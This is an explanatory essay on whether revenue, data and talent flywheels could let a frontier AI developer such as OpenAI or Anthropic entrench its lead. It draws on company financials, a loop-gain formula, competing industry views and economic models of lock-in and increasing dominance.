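# Revenue, data and talent flywheels: could they entrench a frontier AI leader?

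## What a flywheel is and when it would entrench a leader

In business writing, a flywheel is a loop in which an advantage produces resources, such as money, data or skilled people, that enlarge the advantage. The name comes from the heavy wheel that stores motion in an engine and gains speed with each push. Executives and economists now apply the idea to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the best level available. If slightly better models bring a developer more money, more data and better researchers, and these make its next models better still, a small early lead could become a lasting one. Whether it does depends on how much of the lead each turn of the loop reproduces and on what rivals do in the meantime.

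### The revenue, data and talent loops

Suppose a developer releases a model that writes computer code more reliably than any other. Software companies switch to it. Many pay by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes, so the developer's income rises as they use the model more. The developer spends the income on compute, the computing power (mostly AI chips in data centres) that it needs to train models, run experiments and serve customers. With more compute it trains a stronger model, which wins more customers.

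Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, described the same chain at her company in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She called it a flywheel and wrote that "the cycle compounds". By the company's own figures, its compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue (the latest revenue scaled up to a year) grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. These figures don't show whether compute drove revenue or revenue drove compute, because both would have risen in much the same way if investors had paid for most of the chips.

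A developer can spend customers' payments on research only after covering the cost of serving those customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had plenty left over in early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of the year and spent $8.9 billion on compute, with less than a third of that spending going to serve customers. Most of the remaining compute spending went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

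Scale also lowers a leader's average costs. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, pointed out that training is a large fixed cost (they cite an estimate of over $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4), while each further answer from the finished model costs little. The developer with the most customers can therefore spread the training cost over more of them, and cut prices or train a larger model. But Vipra and Korinek also noted that better models require proportionally more compute, so each improvement costs more than the one before.

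The data loop also starts with a better model, but it runs through the model's users. They rate answers, rephrase questions that went wrong and correct faulty code. The developer trains on some of these exchanges and studies others to find out where the model fails, and the improved model attracts more users. Economists call this a data network effect. OpenAI describes its own business this way. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar reported more than a billion active users and wrote that their feedback helps to shape research. A month later, Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) repeated the point, listing "demand, usage, and learning" as the signals that flow back. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek had judged such effects "relatively minor" compared with economies of scale. Whether the loop would entrench a leader depends largely on whether a developer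 learns anything from its billionth user that it did not learn from the first hundred million. If not, a rival with a tenth of the users gets nearly all of the benefit.

In the talent loop, researchers like to work where the best models and the most chips are, and good researchers find methods that get more out of the same chips, which keeps the models ahead and the employer attractive. Vipra and Korinek argued that a newcomer has to fill some posts with people who already work for the market leaders, and they assumed that such people rarely move to a company that lags unless it pays them much more. Some do move, though, and take what they know with them, so the labour market that supplies the leader can also speed up imitation.

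### Growing fast without pulling ahead

Any of these loops can work well without entrenching anyone. If every developer's revenue grows tenfold in two years, the ratio between the leader's revenue and its rivals' stays the same. A company's growth shows whether it is pulling ahead only when compared with its rivals' growth.

OpenAI's revenue grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2025 on Friar's figures, but its lead over Anthropic collapsed over the same years. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. Subtracting Friar's figures for OpenAI, treated as year-end values, leaves Anthropic with about $0.1 billion, $0.5 billion and less than $10 billion. OpenAI went from earning roughly twenty times as much as Anthropic to a little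 more than twice as much, though the subtraction is crude and rounding could change the first remainder considerably. By August 2026 the combined figure had reached $105 billion and Anthropic had almost closed the gap.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, found that after each company passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, although Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold by the time of writing. Anthropic's spending on compute is also growing faster, rising fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026).

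Market concentration is also different from having an entrenched leader. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most advanced models to end up with very few producers, because newcomers can't easily pay the fixed costs. They could well be right even if those producers keep overtaking one another.

### Competitors that need the loop and competitors that don't

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI sales and investors' money. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), they own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The flywheel story fits them best, because a lead in models would increase the income they use to rent hardware, and falling behind would reduce it.

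Google, Meta and Microsoft can spend their profits from search, advertising, social networks or business software on AI whether or not anybody buys their models. A leader's extra revenue is less of an advantage over a competitor that can match it with advertising profits. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, 1.58 million, though the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Anthropic had about 1.19 million and Meta's laboratory about 1 million. The profits of these large companies are limited too. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026), the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

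Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Vipra and Korinek described why a company might do this. Meta, which was behind in 2023, gave its models away to become the main player among outside developers, and a company can also earn money by hosting a free model. The revenue is modest so far. China's six leading AI firms, some of which publish their models, earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, by Epoch AI's count. But these developers can weaken another company's flywheel without having a strong one of their own. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's tests of cyber skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Customers who are content with that quality have a cheap alternative, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported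 that some companies were already looking into cheaper models to rein in their AI spending.

The categories also overlap, which matters for the revenue loop. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes Amazon and Google as investors in Anthropic that, like Microsoft, also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion for compute by 2033, and to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, up to $120.5 billion. So a good part of what Claude's customers pay goes to companies that are training rival models.

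### Loop gain

A small formula makes the condition for a growing lead exact. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Loop gain is the share of a lead in one model generation that reappears in the next, after imitation and reinvestment: above 1 the lead grows, below 1 it shrinks. For the revenue loop alone,

next lead = (p + r × s × c) × present lead

where

- p is the part of the lead that survives imitation by rivals;
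- r is the extra revenue that each unit of lead brings;
- s is the share of that revenue advantage that rivals' outside capital does not match;
- c is the capability that each unit of extra compute buys.

Suppose a leader's model is 10% better than the nearest rival's on some scale of ability. Rivals copy enough that 6 points of that lead survive (p = 0.6). The better model brings in 20% more revenue than the rival has (r = 2). If the rival's investors make up half of that difference (s = 0.5), the leader ends up with 10% more compute, which adds 3 points at 0.3 points of ability per point of compute (c = 0.3). The next lead is 6 + 3 = 9 points. The loop gain is 0.9, so the lead shrinks even though every link in the flywheel works.

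If s = 0.8, the rival's investors cover only a fifth of the revenue difference. The leader then has 16% more compute, which adds 4.8 points to its next lead. That lead is 10.8 points, so the loop gain is 1.08 and the lead grows. With these values, the break-even point is s = ⅔. The lead stays the same if the rival can raise a third of the revenue difference from outside, and shrinks if it can raise more.

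Imitation matters at least as much. If p were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the lead could not grow even if the rival's investors contributed nothing, because 0.4 + 2 × 1 × 0.3 = 1.

Axios thought a winner-take-all outcome unlikely because most big investors will in effect buy a share of the whole industry, which would keep s low by funding the runners-up too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's building programme as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. That would also keep s low if the company in second place could raise money as easily, but it may not be able to. Anthropic, which Axios had put at the front of the race in June 2026, raised $107.3 billion when it sold shares that November, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported. That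 was more than three times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. If investors give more to the leader than to its rivals, outside capital widens the revenue advantage and s goes above 1. In the example, s = 1.2 gives a loop gain of 1.32.

Data and talent each add a term of the same kind inside the bracket. The term is the number of extra users, or better researchers, that a unit of lead attracts, multiplied by how much capability they add and by the share that rivals cannot get some other way. Suppose the terms are 0.06 for data and 0.05 for talent. Each is small, but added to the 0.9 of the first case they bring loop gain to 1.01. Showing that each loop is weak by itself therefore doesn't show that they are weak together.

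### What it would take to be entrenched

In practice, a leader is entrenched if its lead would survive both a rival's unusually good model and a disappointing model of its own. Customers would have to stay through the setback or return soon after, and the leader would need enough money, chips and people to respond within about one model generation. A developer that has stayed ahead only because it hasn't yet faced such a setback isn't entrenched.

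Anthropic had a mild version of this in the third quarter of 2026. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the quarter's slower growth on a period of weaker model quality relative to OpenAI and others, while mentioning claims that use also falls in that season. Revenue had grown to about two and a half times its first-quarter level in the second quarter. In the third it rose 47%, to $16.96 billion, and the company returned to an operating loss, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Revenue may have kept rising despite the weaker models because Anthropic has staying power, or because customers hadn't finished switching when it released a stronger model, Opus 5.5, in September. One quarter is too short to tell which.

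Short records reveal little about loop gain, because small differences in it take a long time to show. In the example, a 10-point lead becomes 9 points or 10.8 after one generation, a difference that could easily be lost in the noise of AI tests. After ten generations (five years, if a generation lasts six months), the lead is 3.5 points or 21.6. Suppose that loop gain is 1.08 and a rival makes a breakthrough worth 12 points. If it comes in the first generation, the leader's 10.8 points become a deficit of 1.2, and the loop then multiplies the rival's lead. If it comes after ten generations, the leader's 21.6 points shrink to 9.6, and it stays ahead. A loop gain above 1 favours whichever company is in front, but it protects a particular company only once its lead is larger than an ordinary surprise.

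## Four views on whether a lead in AI compounds

People who build, fund and study AI companies disagree about whether a lead grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next. At a summit in November 2026, according to the technology newsletter Newcomer, many founders worried that the big AI developers could gain a monopoly on intelligence, while others were largely unconcerned. The argument goes back at least to the spring of 2023, when two documents leaked in which Anthropic told investors that the best developers would soon be impossible to catch, and a Google engineer told his colleagues that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection from competitors. A third view is that the lead will pass to companies that already own cash, chips and distribution (the channels through which a product reaches its users), and a fourth is that automated AI research will matter so much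 that sales hardly count.

### A lead compounds

When Anthropic was about two years old, it told investors in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It wanted to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and $5 billion over two years. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown*, which relays TechCrunch's report on the deck, describes plans for a model ten times as powerful as any then available. Anthropic expected to spend a billion dollars on it and use tens of thousands of chips, and said models of this kind could begin to automate large parts of the economy.

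The simplest argument for that prediction starts from rising costs. If each generation of models costs several times as much as the last, only companies with paying customers for the last one can easily afford the next. A newcomer could raise the money from investors, but once it had spent billions to enter the market, the leaders could immediately cut prices or release a better model they had been holding back. Investors who foresee this won't fund the newcomer, so the leaders may keep it out without doing either.

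Anthropic wrote of several companies, not one, and its argument works best for a small group that pulls ahead of everyone else. The deck was also a pitch to investors, who are more likely to pay now if they think the chance will soon be gone. The models of 2025 and 2026 now exist, so the record of releases can show whether Anthropic was right.

OpenAI's version of the argument came later, in Friar's January 2026 essay. She described a loop in which compute and revenue feed each other, and wrote that OpenAI's ability to serve customers had tracked the compute available to it. With more compute, she wrote, it would have won customers and revenue faster. Her figures for 2024 are 0.6 gigawatts and $6 billion of annualized revenue, and revenue comes to roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in 2023, 2024 and 2025. On this account, demand already exceeded the supply of chips, so a developer whose income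 bought chips sooner would pick up customers that a rival had no capacity to serve. Friar also wrote that companies have to commit to compute years in advance, which would make a gap slow to close.

During 2026 she added more steps to this argument. In a July essay on OpenAI's site she described models that lower their own running costs. GPT-5.6 Sol helped the company's engineers improve the software that serves its models to customers, which cut serving costs by 20%. The day before the essay appeared, the company had reduced the price of another model by 80%. Cheaper answers bring more use and more revenue, and a stronger model can then be used to find further savings.

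By September Friar was making the general claim outright. "These advantages compound", she wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), adding that she was convinced OpenAI could lead through successive generations of AI. She argued that one investment in research improves every product the company sells, and that people who know ChatGPT at home form a habit and bring it to work. People on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. She also described Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip for running models, which the company planned to begin installing by the end of the year. In tests on three public models, the chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per watt at its peak as the commercial systems it was compared with. All these figures come from OpenAI.

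Two months later, OpenAI no longer had the most revenue, which complicated this story. Anthropic had sold nearly $11 billion more than OpenAI in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from The Information that Asianet Newsable cites. Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm put $50 million into OpenAI in 2018–19, replied that quarterly sales were a poor guide to where the companies would be in 2030, and said that "to me revenue is not as important as measuring tokens".

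Khosla argues that OpenAI is spending heavily on research, compute and its own chips, and that the compute gives it a lasting cost advantage. He says this lets OpenAI charge less per token, which is winning it a growing share of all the tokens customers use. Friar's loop needs revenue at every step, whereas a developer following Khosla's plan can fall behind on revenue for years, as long as investors cover the difference. But a share of tokens can turn into a lead in models only if the tokens bring in something besides money, which might be user feedback, habits that keep customers from leaving, or enough volume to justify designing special chips.

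Like Khosla, a Semafor columnist doubted revenue as a measure. A podcast host had criticised him for writing that Anthropic was beating OpenAI among business customers, and in April he conceded that revenue and profit are weak evidence of who will win in the long run. He wanted to know how many tokens each company generated in a day and how many of them earned money. Khosla's colleague Keith Rabois went further and called OpenAI "a monopoly business", The Information reported. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has little faith in token counts. *Sam Altman Questions AI Token-Based Pricing, Calls Tokens 'Fake' Business Units*, in The Hans India, quotes him telling an interviewer that tokens are "fake, from a business value point of view". He had asked a few customers whether they would pay more for the same output if the price came in a consistent number of tokens, even an inflated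 one, and they said they would. If a seller can inflate the count without losing customers, a company that generates a large share of tokens may not be doing a large share of the useful work.

### Leads rotate

The Google memo is the best-known argument on the other side. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, circulated it inside the company in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). A month later, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in the SemiAnalysis newsletter as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. A moat, to investors, is whatever keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. Sernau thought that Google and OpenAI were watching each other while people working on openly available models overtook both.

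Sernau's argument began with the March 2023 leak of LLaMA, a model Meta had shared with researchers. Within weeks, outsiders had trained it to follow instructions and got it running on a laptop. They could work this quickly because of a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Improving a model normally means recalculating all of its billions of adjustable numbers. With LoRA, a developer instead trains a much smaller set of numbers that represents the changes, which can make the update several thousand times smaller. Sernau estimated that this cost about $100 and took less than a day for the most popular model sizes.

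These updates also stack, so a model can keep one person's improvement to its conversation and another's to its reasoning. A company that trains a giant model from scratch loses every improvement that people have made to the old one, so Sernau believed that many quick changes to small models would eventually beat rare changes to large ones. He wrote that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He pointed to Koala, a small model from Berkeley. When its makers asked people to compare its answers with ChatGPT's, people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

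Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good, so a slightly better model would earn little. Sernau also concluded that secrecy could not protect the slight edge that remained, since researchers were regularly leaving Google for competitors. In the loop-gain formula, Sernau's view implies a low p, because imitation would wipe out most of a lead before the next generation, and a low r, because the rest would bring in hardly any revenue.

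Sernau did expect Meta to benefit, because most of the outside work built on LLaMA. Meta was getting free labour from around the world and could put the results straight into its products. He wanted Google to publish some small models of its own and profit from outsiders' work, as it had with Chrome and Android. So his memo contains a flywheel too, but it favours the company whose platform everyone builds on, which need not be the company with the best model.

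By 2026 people were making a broader version of his case, that AI models are becoming a commodity, a product customers choose on price because suppliers' versions are interchangeable. Anthropic listed this risk in the prospectus for its share sale, warning that the differences between advanced models may narrow. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports the warning alongside considerable evidence that the differences are narrowing. Morningstar, an investment research firm, found that the price of processing text with AI had fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimated that open models were only about four months behind closed ones overall, a shorter lag than it measured on cyber skills. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April.

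Falling prices don't have to mean a shrinking market. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, said that total spending on AI would hold up even after a 90% price cut if use kept growing at its current pace. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money that customers spent on Vercel, so many of them were using cheap models for most of their text and paying Anthropic for the part they cared about. A second reason to doubt that leads compound is that, although models may differ in ways customers will pay for, the company with the best one keeps changing. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A company in that position earns a lot from being ahead, but it has to produce a new leading model about twice a year to keep doing so.

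Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* divides the AI competition into phases. OpenAI led the first, which was about chatbots, and in 2025 its revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's. Anthropic overtook it when coding agents, programs that write and run software with little supervision, became the biggest source of business. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, expected Anthropic to take in $53 billion in 2026, while OpenAI expected $35 billion for itself, though Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI subtracts the partners' share. By the time of the share sale, the contest seemed to be entering a third phase, over agents for all kinds of office work. OpenAI's revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, helped by discounts that undercut Anthropic. If each phase rewards a different skill, much of what a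 company gains in one phase is worth less in the next.

Some people who expect models to become commodities don't expect the lead to rotate. Dan Niles, a fund manager, wrote of rising price competition, slowing growth and falling margins at both companies. But if he had to pick one developer to survive commoditization, he would pick Anthropic, because it focused from the start on businesses willing to pay.

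### The lead passes to companies that already own cash, chips and distribution

Sernau thought that small models could approach large ones by training on their answers. But five months later, Vipra and Korinek cited research that found such imitations matched large models on general questions but lacked their breadth and depth. They therefore expected fierce competition among models behind the frontier. At the frontier, they saw a tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one producer can serve more cheaply than several.

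They based this on economies of scope as well as on the number of customers who share the cost of training. Economies of scope are the savings a company makes when it uses one asset for many products. With minor changes, the same model can plan a holiday or check computer code. A company that already sells email, office software, advertising and cloud services can use and charge for each improvement in more products than a company with a single chatbot can.

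Large technology companies also control resources that AI developers need. Vipra and Korinek argue that these companies hold most of the data that people create online, including searches, emails, photos and documents, and that this private data becomes more valuable as developers exhaust the public text on the internet. Google trained its PaLM model on chips of its own design. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time. By 2023, both companies were putting AI into software that hundreds of millions of people already used. Microsoft was charging $30 per user per month for its assistant in Office, and Google planned to charge business customers the same. Vipra and Korinek compared adding AI to existing software with Microsoft's bundling of its web browser with Windows 95.

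They added that developers were giving chatbots away, or selling access at prices that might not cover the cost, to win users. A company can do that for longer if another business funds it. They thought being first also helps, but that a company must keep spending heavily on product development, marketing and distribution to hold on to the advantage. Regulation could also favor large companies, because they can more easily absorb the fixed cost of compliance.

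Vipra and Korinek expected increasingly close ties between AI developers and the large technology companies, but they did not predict that Google or Microsoft would beat OpenAI. Events in 2026 gave people reasons to take their argument further. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic had committed since late 2025 to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026. Anthropic owes that money even if customers leave, and it has no advertising profits to cover losses in a bad year.

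In Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Puts SpaceX In Spotlight*, Brett Winton, chief futurist at ARK Investment Management, argues that owning chips gives SpaceX unusual power over both Anthropic and OpenAI, because it can rent spare computing capacity to either of them or use the same chips to train its own model, Grok. Like the first view, his argument starts from the idea that customers who sign up now may stay for years. A developer should therefore pay SpaceX's price today rather than wait for cheaper capacity it has reserved elsewhere while a rival signs those customers. But if both developers reason this way, the price rises until the supplier collects much of the flywheel's gains.

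In ARK's model, SpaceX earns 55% of the three companies' combined gross profit by 2035. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, more than half of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. However, either company can end the agreements at short notice from early 2027. ARK's venture fund owns stakes in all three companies, the largest in OpenAI.

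Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box, who works with both leading developers, told Hindustan Times that the right product with the right sales effort could matter more than the best model. According to the same article, Google's chatbot, Gemini, had gained ground with consumers over the previous year.

### Automated AI research overrides commerce

In the fourth view, a company gets ahead by automating AI research before anyone else, whatever its sales, whereas in the first three it gets ahead by selling something. The AI Futures Project and Forethought, two research groups that study how fast AI could advance, have written at length about what would happen once AI systems do the research that improves AI.

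The case depends on speed. Turning sales into cash, cash into a data centre, and a data centre into a model can take years. Automated research could be much quicker. A developer would run many copies of its best model as researchers, on chips it already has, and put each improved model to work on the next improvement as soon as it was ready, without waiting for customers to buy anything. The developer might not release its best model, since release would help rivals to copy it. OpenAI already uses models that it doesn't sell. In September 2026, Friar credited one of them with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids.

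An example with invented numbers shows how a small lead could grow. Two developers each improve by 10 points a year on some scale of ability, and one is six months, or 5 points, ahead. At a certain level of ability, research becomes automatic and progress speeds up to 40 points a year. The leader reaches that level first and gains 20 points in the next six months, while its rival gains 5 and only then reaches the same level. The lead is still six months, but it has grown from 5 points to 20, and revenue played no part in the change. If progress speeds up further as the models improve, the gap in points will keep widening.

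Developers weren't at that point in 2026. Friar reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, and that people still set the priorities and judged the results. Her figure measures effort, so it doesn't show how much faster the research went. She also differs from the fourth view in seeing agents as one more part of the commercial flywheel, because they improve the models and infrastructure that customers pay for.

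Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that if models learned to improve themselves even a little, technical change would become rapid and sustained. Only companies that invested even more in marketing, production, distribution and research, all at the same time, would then gain lasting advantages. On their account, self-improving models would make staying ahead more expensive, and companies might still need revenue from customers to help fund it. Much of the disagreement is about compute. A developer can pull ahead with the chips it has if automated researchers mostly need ideas, but it will need more money if they require ever more chips to test those ideas.

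### Where the views part

Some people hold parts of several views. Winton, for example, thinks early customers are worth fighting for and that the owner of the chips will take much of the profit. But the views lead to different expectations on five questions that evidence could answer.

- Does revenue buy a compute advantage? If Friar is right, a developer that outsells its rivals should soon have more compute than they do. Khosla's argument allows a developer with lower sales to stay ahead on compute, and Google and Meta can pay for chips from other businesses. It would help to know whether shares of compute follow shares of revenue, and whose money paid for the chips.
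- Does usage data improve models? Khosla's case for counting tokens is much stronger if it does. Sernau thought that small, carefully chosen data sets, many of them free, did more than size. Researchers can test this by training the same model with different amounts of user data.
- Do researchers gather at the leader? Vipra and Korinek assumed that few would leave for a company that lags, whereas Sernau saw senior people leaving Google at a steady rate. Records of who moved where, before and after the lead changed hands, could show which pattern is stronger.
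- Do channels beat quality? Levie suspects that they might, and both Anthropic's early sales to software developers and Google's reach through its own products bear on the answer. The revealing cases are those in which the best model is not the one already on a person's phone or in their office software.
- Does takeoff strengthen these loops or bypass them? It would strengthen them if developers have to sell AI systems' work to pay for the compute that automated research uses. It would bypass them if a developer with modest sales could pull away on the chips it already has. The evidence to look for is how much faster research goes when AI does more of it, and how much extra compute each gain requires.

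## What economic theory says about leads that grow or shrink

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether a firm that gets ahead will stay ahead. In their models, the answer depends on how customers choose, how cheaply a follower can copy, and how much the firms earn when neither is ahead. Almost all of this work predates today's AI companies, which satisfy some of its assumptions and clearly violate others.

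### Arthur's model of lock-in

The best-known model is Brian Arthur's. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) described how a market could settle on one technology by chance. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals rejected the paper, and it was published six years later as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Silicon Valley took up the idea in the 1990s, which may help explain why technology executives talk about flywheels so readily.

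In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Customers arrive one at a time, buy once, and keep what they bought. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A and half (type S) prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Every adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next buyer, for instance because its makers learn from seeing it in use. A customer's payoff is

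- for type R, aR + r × nA from A, or bR + r × nB from B;
- for type S, aS + s × nA from A, or bS + s × nB from B.

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, a and b measure the customer's own taste for A and B, and r and s are the value that each earlier adoption adds. An S customer chooses A over B once A's lead, nA − nB, exceeds (bS − aS) / s.

Suppose that each customer's favourite technology is worth 10 to them, the other is worth 3, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 2 to its value. The threshold is then 7 / 2 = 3.5, so a lead of four customers is enough for lock-in. If nine people have chosen A and five have chosen B, the next S customer gets 3 + 18 = 21 from A and 10 + 10 = 20 from B, and buys A. From then on everybody buys A, and its advantage grows with each sale. Before that point, the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability.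 With these numbers, lock-in takes 16 customers on average. If A gets two customers ahead, it has a 75% chance of winning.

The result requires r and s to be positive. If earlier adoptions add nothing, everyone follows their own taste and each technology ends up with about half the market. If adoption makes a technology less attractive, customers shift toward the one that is behind. Arthur's example was hydroelectric power, which costs more as the good dam sites run out. A chatbot is somewhat similar if it gets slower or has stricter usage limits when its developer is short of chips. Arthur also noted that two technologies can share the market if the gains from use eventually level off.

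The technology that wins may not be the better one in the long run. Suppose all customers have the same tastes, A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each adoption, and B is worth 8 and gains 3. The first customer picks A, and so does every later one. The tenth customer gets 19 from A but would have got 35 from B if the first nine had chosen it. Still, no single customer gains by being the first to try B. Arthur argued that a government would find this hard to correct, because a small subsidy to the losing technology changes nothing and a large one switches the whole market to it.

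No one owns A or B in this model, so no firm cuts its price, copies its rival or releases a new version. Customers also choose only once, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber can choose again every month.

### The QWERTY dispute

Arthur's working paper used the typewriter keyboard as an example. In 1873 Christopher Sholes designed the QWERTY layout so that his machine's typebars would jam less often, and Remington's sewing-machine factory made about a thousand of the machines. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout and schools taught it. August Dvorak's 1932 layout was reportedly 35% faster but never caught on.

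The economic historian Paul David made the case of the QWERTY keyboard famous in 1985. He argued that employers wanted machines their typists could already use, that typists wanted to learn the layout most employers had, and that switching later was expensive for both. A layout chosen to solve a mechanical problem could therefore remain in use after the problem was gone. David also cited wartime US Navy trials in which the gains from Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

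In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence and found it weak. The Navy trials had poor controls, and Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, was one of the Navy's experts on such studies and seems to have been involved. In a 1956 study by Earle Strong for the US government, QWERTY typists given extra practice improved more than typists retrained on Dvorak's layout. Liebowitz and Margolis added that if retraining paid for itself in ten days, employers would have had a strong incentive to do it.

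QWERTY still won and stayed, but their reply removes the most famous evidence that customers will keep using a product for decades when they would gain by switching. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix for people who build such models, still presents QWERTY and the VHS videotape as inferior technologies that won. The ten-day argument also applies to AI. A company that can recover the cost of switching models within a few weeks will probably switch, so the strength of lock-in depends on how long it takes to recover that cost.

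### Why the firm ahead may try harder

When firms own the technologies, they can compete for the next customer, and the outcome depends on which of them has more to gain. Luis Cabral and Michael Riordan studied this in 1994 for learning by doing, in which a firm's costs fall as it produces more. *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) describes their model, in which two firms compete on price for one buyer at a time over an unlimited number of periods. The firm with more experience always competes harder for the next sale, even when the follower would learn more from making it. But each firm's costs stop falling after a certain number of sales, so a follower that keeps winning occasional buyers will eventually have costs as low as the leader's.

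Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found more generally that the gap between two firms in a race tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profits. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one firm is a step ahead, and will be two steps ahead if it wins the next contest and level with its rival if it loses. Level firms compete so hard on price that each earns only 1, while a firm two steps ahead earns 8 and its rival nothing. Winning is then worth 7 to the leader (8 − 1) but only 1 to the follower (1 − 0), so the leader spends more to win.

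Customers' tastes might instead differ enough for two level firms to earn 3 each, while a firm two steps ahead earns 4.5 and its rival 0.5. The leader then has 1.5 at stake and the follower 2.5, so the follower tries harder. In both cases, the leader's stake minus the follower's equals the firms' combined profit when they are far apart minus their combined profit when they are level (8 − 2 in the first case, 5 − 6 in the second). The prospect of a price war between level firms therefore gives the leader a strong reason to stay ahead.

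Athey and Schmutzler's model covers any number of firms and several kinds of investment. Profit is sales multiplied by margin, so an improvement that raises both is worth more to a firm that already leads in both. Suppose a leader sells 100 units at a margin of $5, a follower sells 50 at $3, and the same improvement would bring either firm 10 more sales and $1 more margin. The leader's profit would rise by $160 and the follower's by $90. The leader's investment also makes the follower's next investment less worthwhile. Athey and Schmutzler proved that under these conditions the firm ahead invests at least as much as the firm behind, provided that improvements don't cost the leader much more and that firms either care mainly about current profits or fix their investment plans in advance. Economists call the general pattern increasing dominance.

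In these models no firm runs short of money. In the flywheel Friar describes, the leader invests more because its revenue allows it to, whereas Athey and Schmutzler's leader invests more because each improvement is worth more to it. If Athey and Schmutzler are right, outside investors don't fully neutralise a leader's advantage by lending to the runner-up, because the runner-up and its funders can expect a lower return on the same research. The loop-gain formula leaves out this difference in returns, because it treats money from rivals' investors only as a question of how much is available.

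Investing more doesn't always raise a firm's market share. Athey and Schmutzler distinguish investments that take customers from rivals, as advertising often does, from those that bring new customers into the market. If two firms have 60 and 40 customers and each gains 20 new ones, the leader's share falls from 60% to 57%. In a fast-growing market, a leader may need to improve much faster than its rivals to raise its share.

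### Why the follower may catch up

The argument for increasing dominance weakens if the leader's past work doesn't help it with the next step. Suppose a radically new technology costs $5 billion to develop, whatever a firm has done before, and brings any firm's quality to 100. A follower starting at 60 gains 40 points, while a leader starting at 80 gains only 20. Athey and Schmutzler treat this as one extreme and steady improvement that costs every firm the same per step as the other. They also point out that if a firm's advantage wears off quickly enough, market shares can converge even when the leader invests more in every period.

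Imitation has a similar effect because it makes catching up cheaper than moving ahead. The model in *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) shows what can happen when followers can't imitate immediately. As the lead grows, the leader's research effort rises and the follower's falls, so the gap widens. This result depends on followers being unable to imitate quickly, and AI developers can't prevent quick imitation.

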